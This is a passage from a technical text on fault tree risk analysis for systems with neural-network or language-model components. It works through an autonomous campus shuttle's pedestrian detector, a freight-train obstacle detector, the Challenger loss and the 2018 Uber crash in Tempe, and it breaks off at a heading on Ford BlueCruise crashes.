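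This works only if the profile and camera have not changed and nobody used the recordings to train the new version. The recordings also cannot show directly whether a new version that reacts later than the old one would brake in time, because they show the shuttle already slowing down once the old version braked. Engineers can treat every such encounter as a possible flip and reconstruct the approach in simulation.

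The weight given to each flip should reflect its hazard as well as its frequency. In the example above, a new miss on a rainy night matters 12.5 times as much as one by day, because the laser stop fails 12.5 times as often on rainy nights. A sensible release rule is to calculate the change in the whole cut set and have a person review each flip in the conditions with the weakest protection.

### Models that change without notice

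A campus that rents its language model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a working draft, gives the similar example of a product that always uses the latest version of a commercial model because newer versions have generally performed better. Some changes stop the model from producing output in the form the product needs, and the developers have to rewrite their prompts. ISO/IEC treats this as a reliability failure of the product, whether or not it counts as one for the model, and suggests measuring how often such breaking changes occur.

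That frequency is a rate per unit of time, but G is the failure probability for a single notice, so the analyst has to convert the frequency before adding it to G. Suppose two changes a year each cause the model to omit one closure in ten until someone notices five days later. The campus then has a faulty model for 10 days a year, or 2.7 percent of the time. With one closure in ten omitted during that time, this adds 2.7 × 10⁻³ to G, which is more than a tested value of 10⁻³. If someone noticed within a day, the addition would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

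A daily test with 30 notices whose correct answers are known would detect such a change on the first day with 96 percent probability. Detecting a rise in G from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² with similar probability would take 299 notices a day. The test should run through the same account and settings as the real notices. It can't identify the cause, since the provider may have changed the weights, the instructions that accompany each request or the processors. Sheng and Lu's more detailed comparisons need the model's internal values, which users of rented models can't usually see.

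If the provider offers a fixed version, the campus should use it and record its exact name and withdrawal date. If not, the analyst should enter a value for G that accounts for breaking changes, or rely on the person who checks the list of paths.

### How long it takes to notice a rise

Suppose the detector's pfd has been 10⁻⁴ and rises to 10⁻³. The operator wants an alarm that detects the rise with 95 percent probability and has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each test period. For n independent encounters, the expected number of misses is n × 10⁻⁴ before the rise and n × 10⁻³ after it. The number of misses approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the operator can compare different alarm limits:

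- With an alarm at one miss, n must be below about 510 to avoid too many false alarms, and the chance of detecting the rise is then only 40 percent.
- With an alarm at two misses, n can be about 3,550, and the chance of detection is 87 percent.
- With an alarm at three misses, n can be 6,300. The chance of detection is 95 percent and the chance of a false alarm 2.6 percent.

The operator therefore needs about 6,300 encounters, or 31 to 32 days of service. The alarm may come earlier, because a pfd of 10⁻³ produces three misses in 3,000 encounters on average. The expected number of failures to brake during the full 6,300 encounters is 0.07. Counting misses is much faster than waiting for a failure to brake, since at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter the first would come after 455 days on average.

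The calculation assumes that the operator learns of every miss immediately. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Quality of the labels | Time to reach 95% detection |
|---|---|
| Every miss known at once | 32 days |
| Every miss known after a two-week review | 46 days |
| Half of the misses never found | 63 days |
| Reviewers check a random tenth of encounters | 315 days |

Missing labels do more harm when they are not missing at random. If rain makes the second sensor unreliable, the operator may never see a rise in misses that occurs only on rainy nights. Delayed labels can also bias the estimate. An operator who counts the past fortnight's unreviewed encounters as successes adds 2,800 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, just when a new version may be causing more misses. Only reviewed encounters should be counted.

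Labels depend on good logs. Salako and Muhammad would record the inputs needed to judge each decision later, the software version, and tags for the operating conditions. In a large American field trial of connected vehicles, the recorders stored sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added details such as lighting and weather. With such records, the shuttle's operator can distinguish the three causes of a rise. If the current software gives different results on old recordings, the software has changed. If the miss rate in each condition is stable but the conditions occur in different proportions, the profile has changed. If reviewers now reject outputs that they used to accept for similar images, the definition of a correct output has changed.

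### A maintenance procedure

The operator and the analyst can combine these checks into a routine:

1. **Record what the value describes.** The entry for N should name the version of the network, threshold, tracking software and camera, the operational profile, the period of the data and the numbers of encounters and misses. For version 2, the entry would be 10 misses in 10,000 encounters, with an upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻³ at 95 percent confidence.
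2. **Set an expiry condition.** This can be a date, a number of encounters or an event such as the start of winter.
3. **Compare counts with the assumed rate.** The operator fixes the alarm limit in advance and keeps separate counts for each version and for the most dangerous conditions. Several misses on one foggy evening may have a single cause, so someone should examine them before deciding that the rate has risen.
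4. **Re-estimate after named triggers.** These include any change to the recorded software or hardware, a new route, building work, a new rule about when to brake, an alarm from the counts and notice of a change from a model provider.
5. **Decide what applies in the meantime.** The operator can return to the previous version if the profile has not changed, restrict the service, or set N to 1 until new evidence arrives.

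*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) also offers a way to choose the expiry date. It derives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the risk of a mishap stays below an accepted limit. In a simplified example where the top event's probability is known to be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the chance of a failure to brake stays below 10 percent for about 9,600 encounters. One shuttle reaches that number in 48 days and five shuttles in less than ten. Bishop and colleagues therefore use the planned fleet size to convert the horizon into calendar time. Their calculation assumes a constant pfd, so an update or a change of profile ends the horizon early.

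## Calculating the tree with an uncertain value

Version 2 of the shuttle's detector missed 10 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, so N could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. If the analyst enters only 10⁻³ in the tree, the result looks as exact as if N were known. The analyst can instead enter a range or a distribution for N and show how much the result depends on it.

### Ranges and distributions

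The simplest method is to calculate the tree twice, once with each end of the range. In a tree with only AND and OR gates and independent events, raising the probability of a basic event never lowers the probability of the top event, so the two results are the limits of the top event's probability. With H and B unchanged, that probability is between 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. If several events have ranges, the upper limit assumes every estimate is too low at once, which is usually improbable.

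*Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) refines this method by giving each value a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert considers an N of 10⁻³ fully possible and rules out values below 5 × 10⁻⁴ or above 2 × 10⁻³, and the degree of possibility changes linearly between these values. The values with a possibility of at least 0.5 then run from 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻³, which puts the top event between 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Repeating this at other levels gives the degree of possibility of each top event value. These degrees are not probabilities, so the campus cannot use them to determine how likely the shuttle is to exceed a target.

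For that, the analyst needs a probability distribution for each uncertain value and can proceed by simulation:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain basic event from its distribution.
2. Calculate the top event with these values.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 10,000 times.
4. Report the mean of the results and the values below which 5 and 95 percent of them fall.

*Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) points out that only the basic events need to be given distributions, because the gates determine the distribution of every higher event.

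The table compares two records for the detector. Both calculations start from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and keep H and B fixed.

| Record | Distribution of N | Mean of the top event | 5 percent lie below | 95 percent lie below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 499 encounters | Beta(0.5, 499.5) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 misses in 10,000 encounters | Beta(10.5, 9,990.5) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

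The means are almost equal, but the failure probability is much more uncertain with the short record. If the campus accepts a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, the shuttle has a 17 percent chance of exceeding that limit given the short record and about a 1 percent chance given the longer one. An analyst who may report only one number should report the mean, because it is the assessor's probability that the shuttle fails to brake in the next encounter. For the short record, the median is only half the mean.

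The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, about the model and about completeness. The simulation covers only uncertainty about parameters. If the analyst has drawn the wrong gate or forgotten a cause, the simulated range can be narrow and still miss the true value.

### Which events dominate

Two measures show how much each basic event matters. Birnbaum importance is the change in the top event's probability when the probability of one basic event goes from 0 to 1:

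I(N) = P(top event if N = 1) − P(top event if N = 0).

For the shuttle, this is about (H + B) − H = B = 0.01. Any reduction in N therefore lowers the top event by a hundredth of that amount. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing the basic event. For N, it is

(N × B) / (H + N × B) = 10⁻⁵ / (1.1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 91 percent.

| Basic event | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
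|---|---|---|
| Braking hardware fails (H) | 1 | 9% |
| Detector misses the pedestrian (N) | 0.01 | 91% |
| Laser stop fails (B) | 0.001 | 91% |

H has the highest Birnbaum importance because nothing backs up the brakes, so any increase in H raises the probability of the top event by the same amount. But H is already so small that halving it would lower the risk by only 4.5 percent. Halving either N or B would lower the risk by 45 percent, so the campus can choose whichever is cheaper to improve.

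The Birnbaum importance of N equals B, so an analyst can calculate it before anyone has tested the detector. The Fussell-Vesely importance depends on N and ranges from 4 to 97 percent over the middle 90 percent of the Beta(0.5, 499.5) distribution. The cut set of N and B contributes more risk than H whenever N exceeds 10⁻⁴, which has a probability of 75 percent under this distribution. After 499 encounters, the analyst should report that the detector probably accounts for most of the risk, and after 10,000 encounters with 10 misses, that it almost certainly does.

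### One uncertain value used twice

Suppose the campus also wants to know the probability that the detector misses two unrelated pedestrians, one on the way out and another on the way back. For any fixed N, the two encounters are independent, so the probability of missing both is N². Because N is uncertain, the analyst needs the mean of N², which is the variance plus the square of the mean, as for two calls to the language model. Beta(0.5, 499.5) has a mean of 10⁻³ and a variance of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the mean of N² is about 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻⁶. Entering 10⁻³ twice would give 10⁻⁶, a third of the correct value.

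The reason is that the first miss is evidence about N. After it, the distribution becomes Beta(1.5, 499.5), with a mean of 3 × 10⁻³. Multiplying this mean by the first miss's probability of 10⁻³ again gives 3 × 10⁻⁶. The error grows with each further use of N. For three unrelated misses, the correct probability is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, 15 times the product of the means.

Nuclear risk analysts call this effect state-of-knowledge correlation. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) explains that it arises when analysts estimate the failure data of identical or similar components from a common source. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, covers it in guidance that complements the NRC's. A simulation accounts for it by drawing N once per run and using that value everywhere N appears. Software that draws a new value for each basic event wrongly gives 10⁻⁶.

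This correction accounts only for shared uncertainty about the value. The error can be far larger if the failures themselves depend on each other. Two copies of the detector that receive the same images miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 10⁻³, not 3 × 10⁻⁶. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) evaluates the fault tree of a pressure tank under independence, mixed dependence and unknown dependence. If the dependence between two events is unknown, the probability that both occur can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities. For the shuttle's N and B, that is 10⁻³, a hundred times the product.

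### The obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) did such a calculation, from a neural network to a hazard rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour. The system detects obstacles for freight trains that run without staff on ordinary open tracks at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The top event is that the system reports no obstacle when one is present. The tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues took this rate from earlier railway studies, which argued that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

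The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel finds one. A final voter stops the train unless all three modules agree. A dangerous miss therefore requires all six channels to miss the obstacle. The assessment has five steps:

1. A fault tree for one module sets out how a miss can occur. Either both channels fail together, or they disagree and the module's voter handles the disagreement wrongly.
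2. Tests estimate the probability that each channel misses an obstacle.
3. A statistical test checks whether the two channels are independent.
4. A Markov model, which describes the module as a set of states with rates of moving between them, combines these probabilities with sensor and voter faults. The channel errors remain symbols in the model, so the result is a formula into which engineers can insert measured values later.
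5. A final calculation combines the three modules.

With an error probability of 0.04 per channel, the module misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.0016. This is just 0.04 × 0.04, because sensor and voter faults hardly matter. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a spell of degraded images occurs twice a day, so the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times below the limit. One module alone would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The original paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the later companion report has the correct product.) Two modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly too high, which is why the design needs a third.

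### Where the 0.04 comes from

The value of 0.04 is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues cite published results suggesting that neither kind of channel achieves an error probability below 0.02. The companion report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), describes two ways to measure the error probability. One is to test the network on randomly chosen images of obstacles. This takes about 368,000 images for an error near 0.04, with a margin of 0.001 and 99.9 percent confidence.

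The other way, which Peleska and colleagues prefer, uses the network's internal mathematics. Two images belong to the same class if changes that leave the network's output exactly the same can turn one into the other. The engineers test random images in batches large enough to reach every known class, count the misses and calculate an upper confidence limit. They add an allowance for classes that no test image has reached, assuming that the network misses every obstacle in them.

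No public collection of railway obstacles existed, so the worked example uses invented data, with ten types of obstacle, 165 classes of missed obstacles and five batches of 90,000 images. It gives an upper limit of about 0.021 on the probability of a miss, measured over all images. Half the images contain no obstacle, so a miss in 2 percent of all images is a miss in 4 percent of those with an obstacle. The correct input for the tree is the second figure. An analyst could easily enter 0.02 instead of 0.04, which would make the hazard rate 64 times too low because the tree multiplies the failure probabilities of six channels.

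An estimate of the average error requires a random sample of the obstacles that trains actually meet, and neither plain random testing nor testing by classes provides one. Peleska and colleagues object to plain random testing because obstacles that look different to people may not exercise different parts of the network, but the estimate does not require them to. The classes are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a list of obstacles would omit.

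### The assumptions that carry the result

The system could meet the hazard limit even if the error probability were well above 0.04. If all six channels are independent and each misses one obstacle in ten, the hazard rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within the limit. If the channels share an error probability that is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.06, the mean hazard rate is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, nearly six times the published figure but far below the limit.

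Independence matters much more. Suppose all six channels miss the same obstacle in a share c of cases, for example because a dark object lies on a dark track. This adds (2/24) × c to the hazard rate, which alone reaches the limit if c is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one obstacle in about 830,000. For this to happen, all six channels would have to share only one in 33,000 of a single channel's misses. To rule this out directly at 95 percent confidence, engineers would need to test about 2.5 million obstacles without a common miss.

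The proposed independence test cannot replace that evidence. For each image, it identifies the pixels that determined each channel's result and checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. But channels that rely on different pixels can still both fail in poor light, and two good channels will often rely on the same pixels because that is where the obstacle is. The test also compares only the two channels within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the three modules are independent because their training and software differ. They treat fog, snow and sandstorms separately, expecting at least one channel to detect that its images are degraded and stop the train.

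Another weakness is that the formula for the three modules leaves out the final voter. Even a voter that just met the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour would have about 30 times the failure rate calculated for the whole system. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that adding modules does not make the voter safer and suggest duplicating it too.

The design's low miss rate also comes with more false alarms. With the invented figures from the companion report, a channel raises a false alarm on 4 percent of images without an obstacle. If six channels did so independently, at least one would raise an alarm on 22 percent of these images, and the train could hardly move. Requiring an alarm to persist over several images would help, but it would change the definition of a miss and therefore the 0.04. Peleska and colleagues suggest that with better channels, the system might later accept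 agreement between two of three modules, which would reduce unnecessary stops.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 permits this use of redundancy only for random hardware faults, and they rely on UL 4600 for the neural network. Their work is most useful as a template in which other engineers can replace the assumed values, and the figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ is not evidence that a real train would be that safe.

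### When no defensible value exists

Sometimes the analyst has no data for N, or the data come from conditions too different from the shuttle's. Leaving the event out is the worst response, because it amounts to setting N to 0. The tree's result would then be just H, or 10⁻⁶, and the shuttle would look eleven times safer than with the tested value.

The most cautious choice is to set N to 1. The campus then needs no evidence about the detector, and retraining the detector does not change the tree. But to keep the top event at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, B would have to fall from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵, so the designers would need a far better laser stop or several independent ones. Alternatively, the analyst can set N to 1 only for conditions that nobody has tested, such as the condition "other" for rare encounters.

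A second choice is to calculate backwards from a target T for the top event:

largest tolerable N = (T − H) / B.

For a target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the tolerable N is 1.9 × 10⁻³. The developers can check this requirement at 95 percent confidence with about 1,580 encounters without a miss. If the target were 2 × 10⁻⁶, the tolerable N would be 10⁻⁴ and the test would need almost 30,000 encounters. If the target were below H, no detector could meet it and the designers would have to improve the brakes first.

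The formula also shows how improving the rest of the design can reduce the testing the detector needs. Lowering B to 10⁻³ raises the tolerable N in the first example to 1.9 × 10⁻², which takes only about 160 encounters to check. The manufacturer then has to prove the lower value of B, but this is usually easier for a simple device. The result also depends on N and B being independent, so the analyst should repeat the calculation for rain and darkness. Until someone has tested the detector, the tolerable value is only a requirement, like the limit for missed signs in the aircraft example. If the analyst entered it as an estimate, the tree would meet its target regardless of how well the detector works.

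The third choice is to leave the branch qualitative, as with deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The analyst then gives no total for the top event and labels any calculated part as incomplete. Design rules replace the numerical target. For example, the campus can require that no cut set consist of the detector alone, and that the safeguard behind it use a different kind of sensor and have its own power supply. The analyst can still add a bound for an omitted cause if its effect can be limited. The NRC describes such bounding analyses as a way to address contributors missing from a risk model. For the shuttle, if staff can show that attempts to fool the detector affect at most one encounter in 10,000, and that the laser stop still works in 99 percent of those encounters, the attempts add at most 10⁻⁶ to the probability of the top event.

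An analyst can try these choices in order of effort. If the tree meets its target with N set to 1, N needs no further work. If it does not, the analyst can calculate backward to find how good the detector has to be, then use the number of test encounters needed to judge whether the developers can demonstrate it. If they cannot, the campus has to strengthen the other safeguards or restrict the service.

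## Using the estimate after an accident

Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian without having braked. Investigators now want to know which minimal cut set caused the collision, rather than how probable it was. They may build a retrospective fault tree, which sets out and weighs the possible causes of an accident that has already happened. The value of N affects which component they suspect first.

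### From prediction to cause

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a cut set C occurred, given that the top event T did:

P(C given T) = P(T given C) × P(C) / P(T).

A cut set is by definition enough to cause the top event, so P(T given C) is 1 and the rule reduces to P(C) / P(T). For the cut set of N and B, this is

share = (N × B) / (H + N × B).

The formula is the same as for the Fussell-Vesely importance of N, but here it gives the probability that this accident involved a missed pedestrian and a failed laser stop. Both cut sets could have occurred together, but this is so unlikely that the shares add up to almost exactly 100 percent.

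| Value of N | Where it comes from | Share of the detector's branch | Share of the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | An optimistic test | 9% | 91% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Daytime encounters | 67% | 33% |
| 10⁻³ | All encounters | 91% | 9% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻² | Rainy nights | 99.7% | 0.3% |

With the optimistic figure, investigators would expect the brakes to be at fault in ten out of eleven such accidents and would take them apart first. But if N is really 10⁻³, the detector's branch is responsible in ten out of eleven, and the shuttle's computer may overwrite the camera images while mechanics look for a brake fault that probably isn't there.

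The share helps investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't determine what to repair. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe fault tree analysis as a decision tool that helps managers find weaknesses and prioritize improvements. If the detector's branch caused the accident, the laser stop failed too, so the campus can improve either the detector or the laser stop.

### Choosing the conditions

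The accident happened on a rainy night, so the rainy-night value is better than the average. But investigators know much more than that. The pedestrian carried an open umbrella, walked away from the shuttle and was behind the library. The more of these details they include, the fewer comparable encounters they have. With invented test records:

| Description of the encounter | Encounters | Misses | 95% interval for N | Share of the detector's branch |
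|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 540 | 18 | 2.0% to 5.2% | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| Rainy night, open umbrella | 20 | 4 | 5.7% to 44% | 99.8% to 99.98% |
| Rainy night, open umbrella, behind the library, walking away | 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 99.99% |

Adding the umbrella makes the estimate of N much less precise but hardly changes the share, so the investigators can leave the description at "rainy night". In general, they can add detail as long as the data still support an estimate and the detail could change the conclusion.

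Investigators also have to use the same conditions for every event in the tree. If rain makes brake failure a hundred times more probable, H rises to 10⁻⁴ and the detector's share falls from 99.7 to 77 percent. If the laser stop also fails in one rainy-night encounter in ten, as in an earlier example, the share rises again to 97 percent. An investigator who adjusted only N for the rain would overestimate the probability that the detector caused the accident.

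If the description of the accident includes the failure itself, the estimate is useless. The miss rate among encounters "in which the detector reported nothing" is 100 percent, regardless of how often the detector fails in the rain. A freely chosen description can also produce almost any estimate. Twenty yes-or-no details allow about a million combinations, and some will contain a cluster of misses by chance. It is safer to use the conditions that the engineers defined for testing before the accident.

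### Replaying the recorded images

All these rates are substitutes for knowing what the detector did in the accident. If the shuttle stored its camera images, investigators can find out:

1. Preserve the raw images with their times, and the exact version of the network, threshold, tracking software and brake logic.
2. Replay a few hours of normal service from before the accident, and check that the outputs match those in the shuttle's log.
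3. Replay the accident, and note whether the software triggers the brakes before the shuttle is 6 metres from the pedestrian.

If the replay reliably shows a miss, the investigators set N to 1 for this encounter, and the detector branch's share becomes B / (H + B), or 99.99 percent. If the replay reliably shows a detection in time, they set N to 0 and the branch drops out. Either result replaces the estimate from the tests, so an optimistic estimate does no further harm. Inspecting the brakes and reading the laser scanner's log can settle H and B in the same way.

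The test value still matters if the replay is unreliable. Suppose it shows a miss in 95 percent of the cases in which the detector really missed the pedestrian, and in 2 percent of those in which it did not. Bayes' rule then gives these shares for the detector's branch:

| Assumed N | Before the replay | Replay shows a miss | Replay shows a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 83% | 0.5% |
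| 10⁻³ | 91% | 99.8% | 34% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻² | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 95% |

After an accident on a rainy night, a replay that shows a detection is not enough to rule out a detector failure if the replay is unreliable. Investigators should first find out why the replay might differ from the original run.

The raw images are often missing. Many systems store only a list of detected objects or a compressed video, and compression changes the pixels the network receives. A replay on a newer version of the software shows only whether the new version would have avoided the accident. If the shuttle's computer was overloaded and skipped every second image, a replay on a fast office computer processes images that the detector never received. In that case, the original log of the detector's outputs is better evidence than any replay.

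Replaying a closure notice through the language model may not give a clear answer, because its output is partly random. If the campus kept the list of paths that the model produced, investigators can read it. If not, they can run the notice 100 times with the original settings. If 30 of the lists omit the closure, they can use about 0.3 for this notice in place of G, the average over all notices, though they still won't know what the model wrote on the day.

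### How investigations go wrong

An average rate can mislead in either direction. For an accident on a sunny afternoon, the average N of 10⁻³ gives the brakes a share of only 9 percent, while the daytime value gives them 33 percent. Investigators who relied on the average might retrain the detector and return the shuttle to service with a faulty brake.

Missing branches are harder to notice. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge an incomplete tree for the event "a car fails to start". Experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 cars that would not start belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree without three of the branches. They should have assigned the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they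 assigned too few there and so overestimated the branches they could see. Students made the same error.

Later experiments confirmed the effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for it, including that people do not think of causes the tree doesn't mention. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. According to *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people, even leading experts in decision analysis, start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little.

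If this explanation is right, the way investigators divide up the causes affects their judgement. A list of "brake pads, brake fluid, wiring, detector" suggests a starting probability of 25 percent for the detector, while "brakes, detector in rain, detector in darkness, detector and umbrellas" suggests 75 percent. Investigators who have to rely on judgement should give several people different lists and compare their answers.

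The calculated shares can be wrong if the tree is missing a branch. Suppose the shuttle's control software sometimes withholds a braking command from both devices while it checks for a false alarm, and that this prevents braking in one encounter in 100,000. When the tree includes this event, the control software and the detector's branch each have a share of 48 percent, and the brakes have 5 percent. If the tree omits it, the detector's branch has a share of 91 percent, and the campus might spend a year retraining the detector and remove less than half of the risk.

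Hindsight distorts judgements about the people who built and tested the system. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, on intelligence failures, warns that critics who know the outcome overrate how well they would have done and understate the difficulties at the time. The umbrella looks like an obvious danger after the shuttle accident, but beforehand it may have been one of 200 known weaknesses, most of which never hurt anyone. Investigators who forget the other 199 may blame one engineer and add umbrella pictures to the training data, when a better laser stop would have protected against many of the weaknesses at once. They can reduce this effect by asking reviewers who do not know what happened to use the records from before the accident to rank the dangers.

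A low failure probability also does not rule out the detector as the cause of an accident. Every cause of a rare accident is rare, so investigators have to compare the probability of a miss with the probabilities of the other possible causes. The supplier may argue that a miss is very unlikely to have caused the accident because the detector misses only one pedestrian in 100,000, but even with that figure, the detector's branch accounts for one accident in eleven.

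The accident is also evidence that the supplier's figure is wrong. Suppose that before the accident an investigator gave N a 90 percent chance of being 10⁻⁵ and a 10 percent chance of being 10⁻³. The top event is ten times more probable in the second case, so after the accident the chance that N is 10⁻³ rises to 53 percent. The share of the detector's branch is then 52 percent instead of 9. The investigator gets the same share by putting the mean of N, 1.09 × 10⁻⁴, into the formula. Using the most probable value, 10⁻⁵, would again lead the investigator to focus on the brakes.

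Investigators can also infer too much from one accident. If the shuttle had completed only 1,000 encounters, its observed rate of failure to brake would be one in 1,000, about 90 times the predicted 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But if a hundred campuses ran the same shuttle and each had completed 1,000 encounters, the predicted rate would give 1.1 accidents on average, so one accident somewhere would be unsurprising. The investigators are looking at this campus only because the accident happened there. To revise the rate, they should count every encounter on all the campuses over a period chosen independently of the accident. Otherwise the campus may replace a detector that is performing as predicted.

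The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows that a single accident can still be strong evidence against a very low estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated it, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would be 22 percent if the engineers' figure were right and 0.025 percent if the managers' were. Someone who began 99 percent confident in the managers' figure and 1 percent confident in the engineers' should have been about 90 percent confident in the engineers' figure after the accident. Selection matters little here because the calculation includes every flight up to the accident.

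### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), partly from a playback of the car's sensor data.

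| Seconds before impact | What the car's records and videos show |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that she is in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second |
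| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors therefore detected her. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An investigator whose fault tree had a basic event called "the system does not detect the pedestrian" would have set it to 0 and might have looked for a fault in the brakes. The system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip, and the NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition as a factor.

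The following tree is the author's own reconstruction, not the NTSB's. Its top event is "the car does not avoid a pedestrian crossing the road", and an AND gate joins three events:

- **Late recognition (R):** the software recognises the danger too late for normal braking.
- **No emergency braking (E):** no automatic system brakes hard once the danger is clear.
- **No takeover (O):** the operator does not intervene in time.

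R could in principle have had a failure probability per encounter with a crossing pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but calculating that probability would also require knowing how many pedestrians crossed in front of the cars and how the software handled each one. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be a rate for the top event, after any interventions by operators, and not an estimate of R. That rate would also be biased upward, because the investigators were looking at this route because someone had died there.

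E followed almost entirely from the design. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber's own system suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and afterwards braked hard only if that could still prevent a crash. In a situation like this one, E had a probability close to 1. An analyst who took a failure rate for emergency braking from Volvo's tests would have been wrong, because Volvo's system was switched off.

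There was some evidence for estimating O, but not enough to calculate how often operators in general looked away. The operator looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and records show that her phone was streaming a television programme. This describes only one person on one trip. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the preceding year, but it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after somebody reported a problem.

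R and O were also not independent. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to notice an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. If Uber had made R ten times less frequent by improving its software, O might have become more probable, in which case the product of the two would have fallen by less than a factor of ten.

After the crash, the car's log and the videos established all three events. There was only one cut set left, so Bayes' rule had nothing more to weigh. The investigators could turn to which changes would have prevented the crash, and the NTSB collected three kinds of evidence on this:

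- An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to react in time.
- In Volvo's simulation, its standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three.
- In Uber's simulation, a version of its software from September 2018 recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

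The 17 out of 20 result is not a success probability of 85 percent, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of walking speeds and angles, not to match how often pedestrians walk that way. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Uber's result is weaker evidence of general improvement because its engineers already knew about the crash when they finished the later version, and a fix can handle one recorded accident without handling similar ones. The original log, not this simulation, records what the software did in March.

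The figures also show why investigators should not repair only the most conspicuous event, which here is the one-second suppression. The software also limited how quickly the car's braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds and limits suggests that, with this limit but without the suppression, the car would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph if she was still in its path. With the looser limit that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Earlier recognition or an attentive operator would have helped far more.

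The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber changed several parts of the tree at once by making the software keep an object's history, removing the suppression, leaving Volvo's emergency braking on and putting a second person in the car.

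### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

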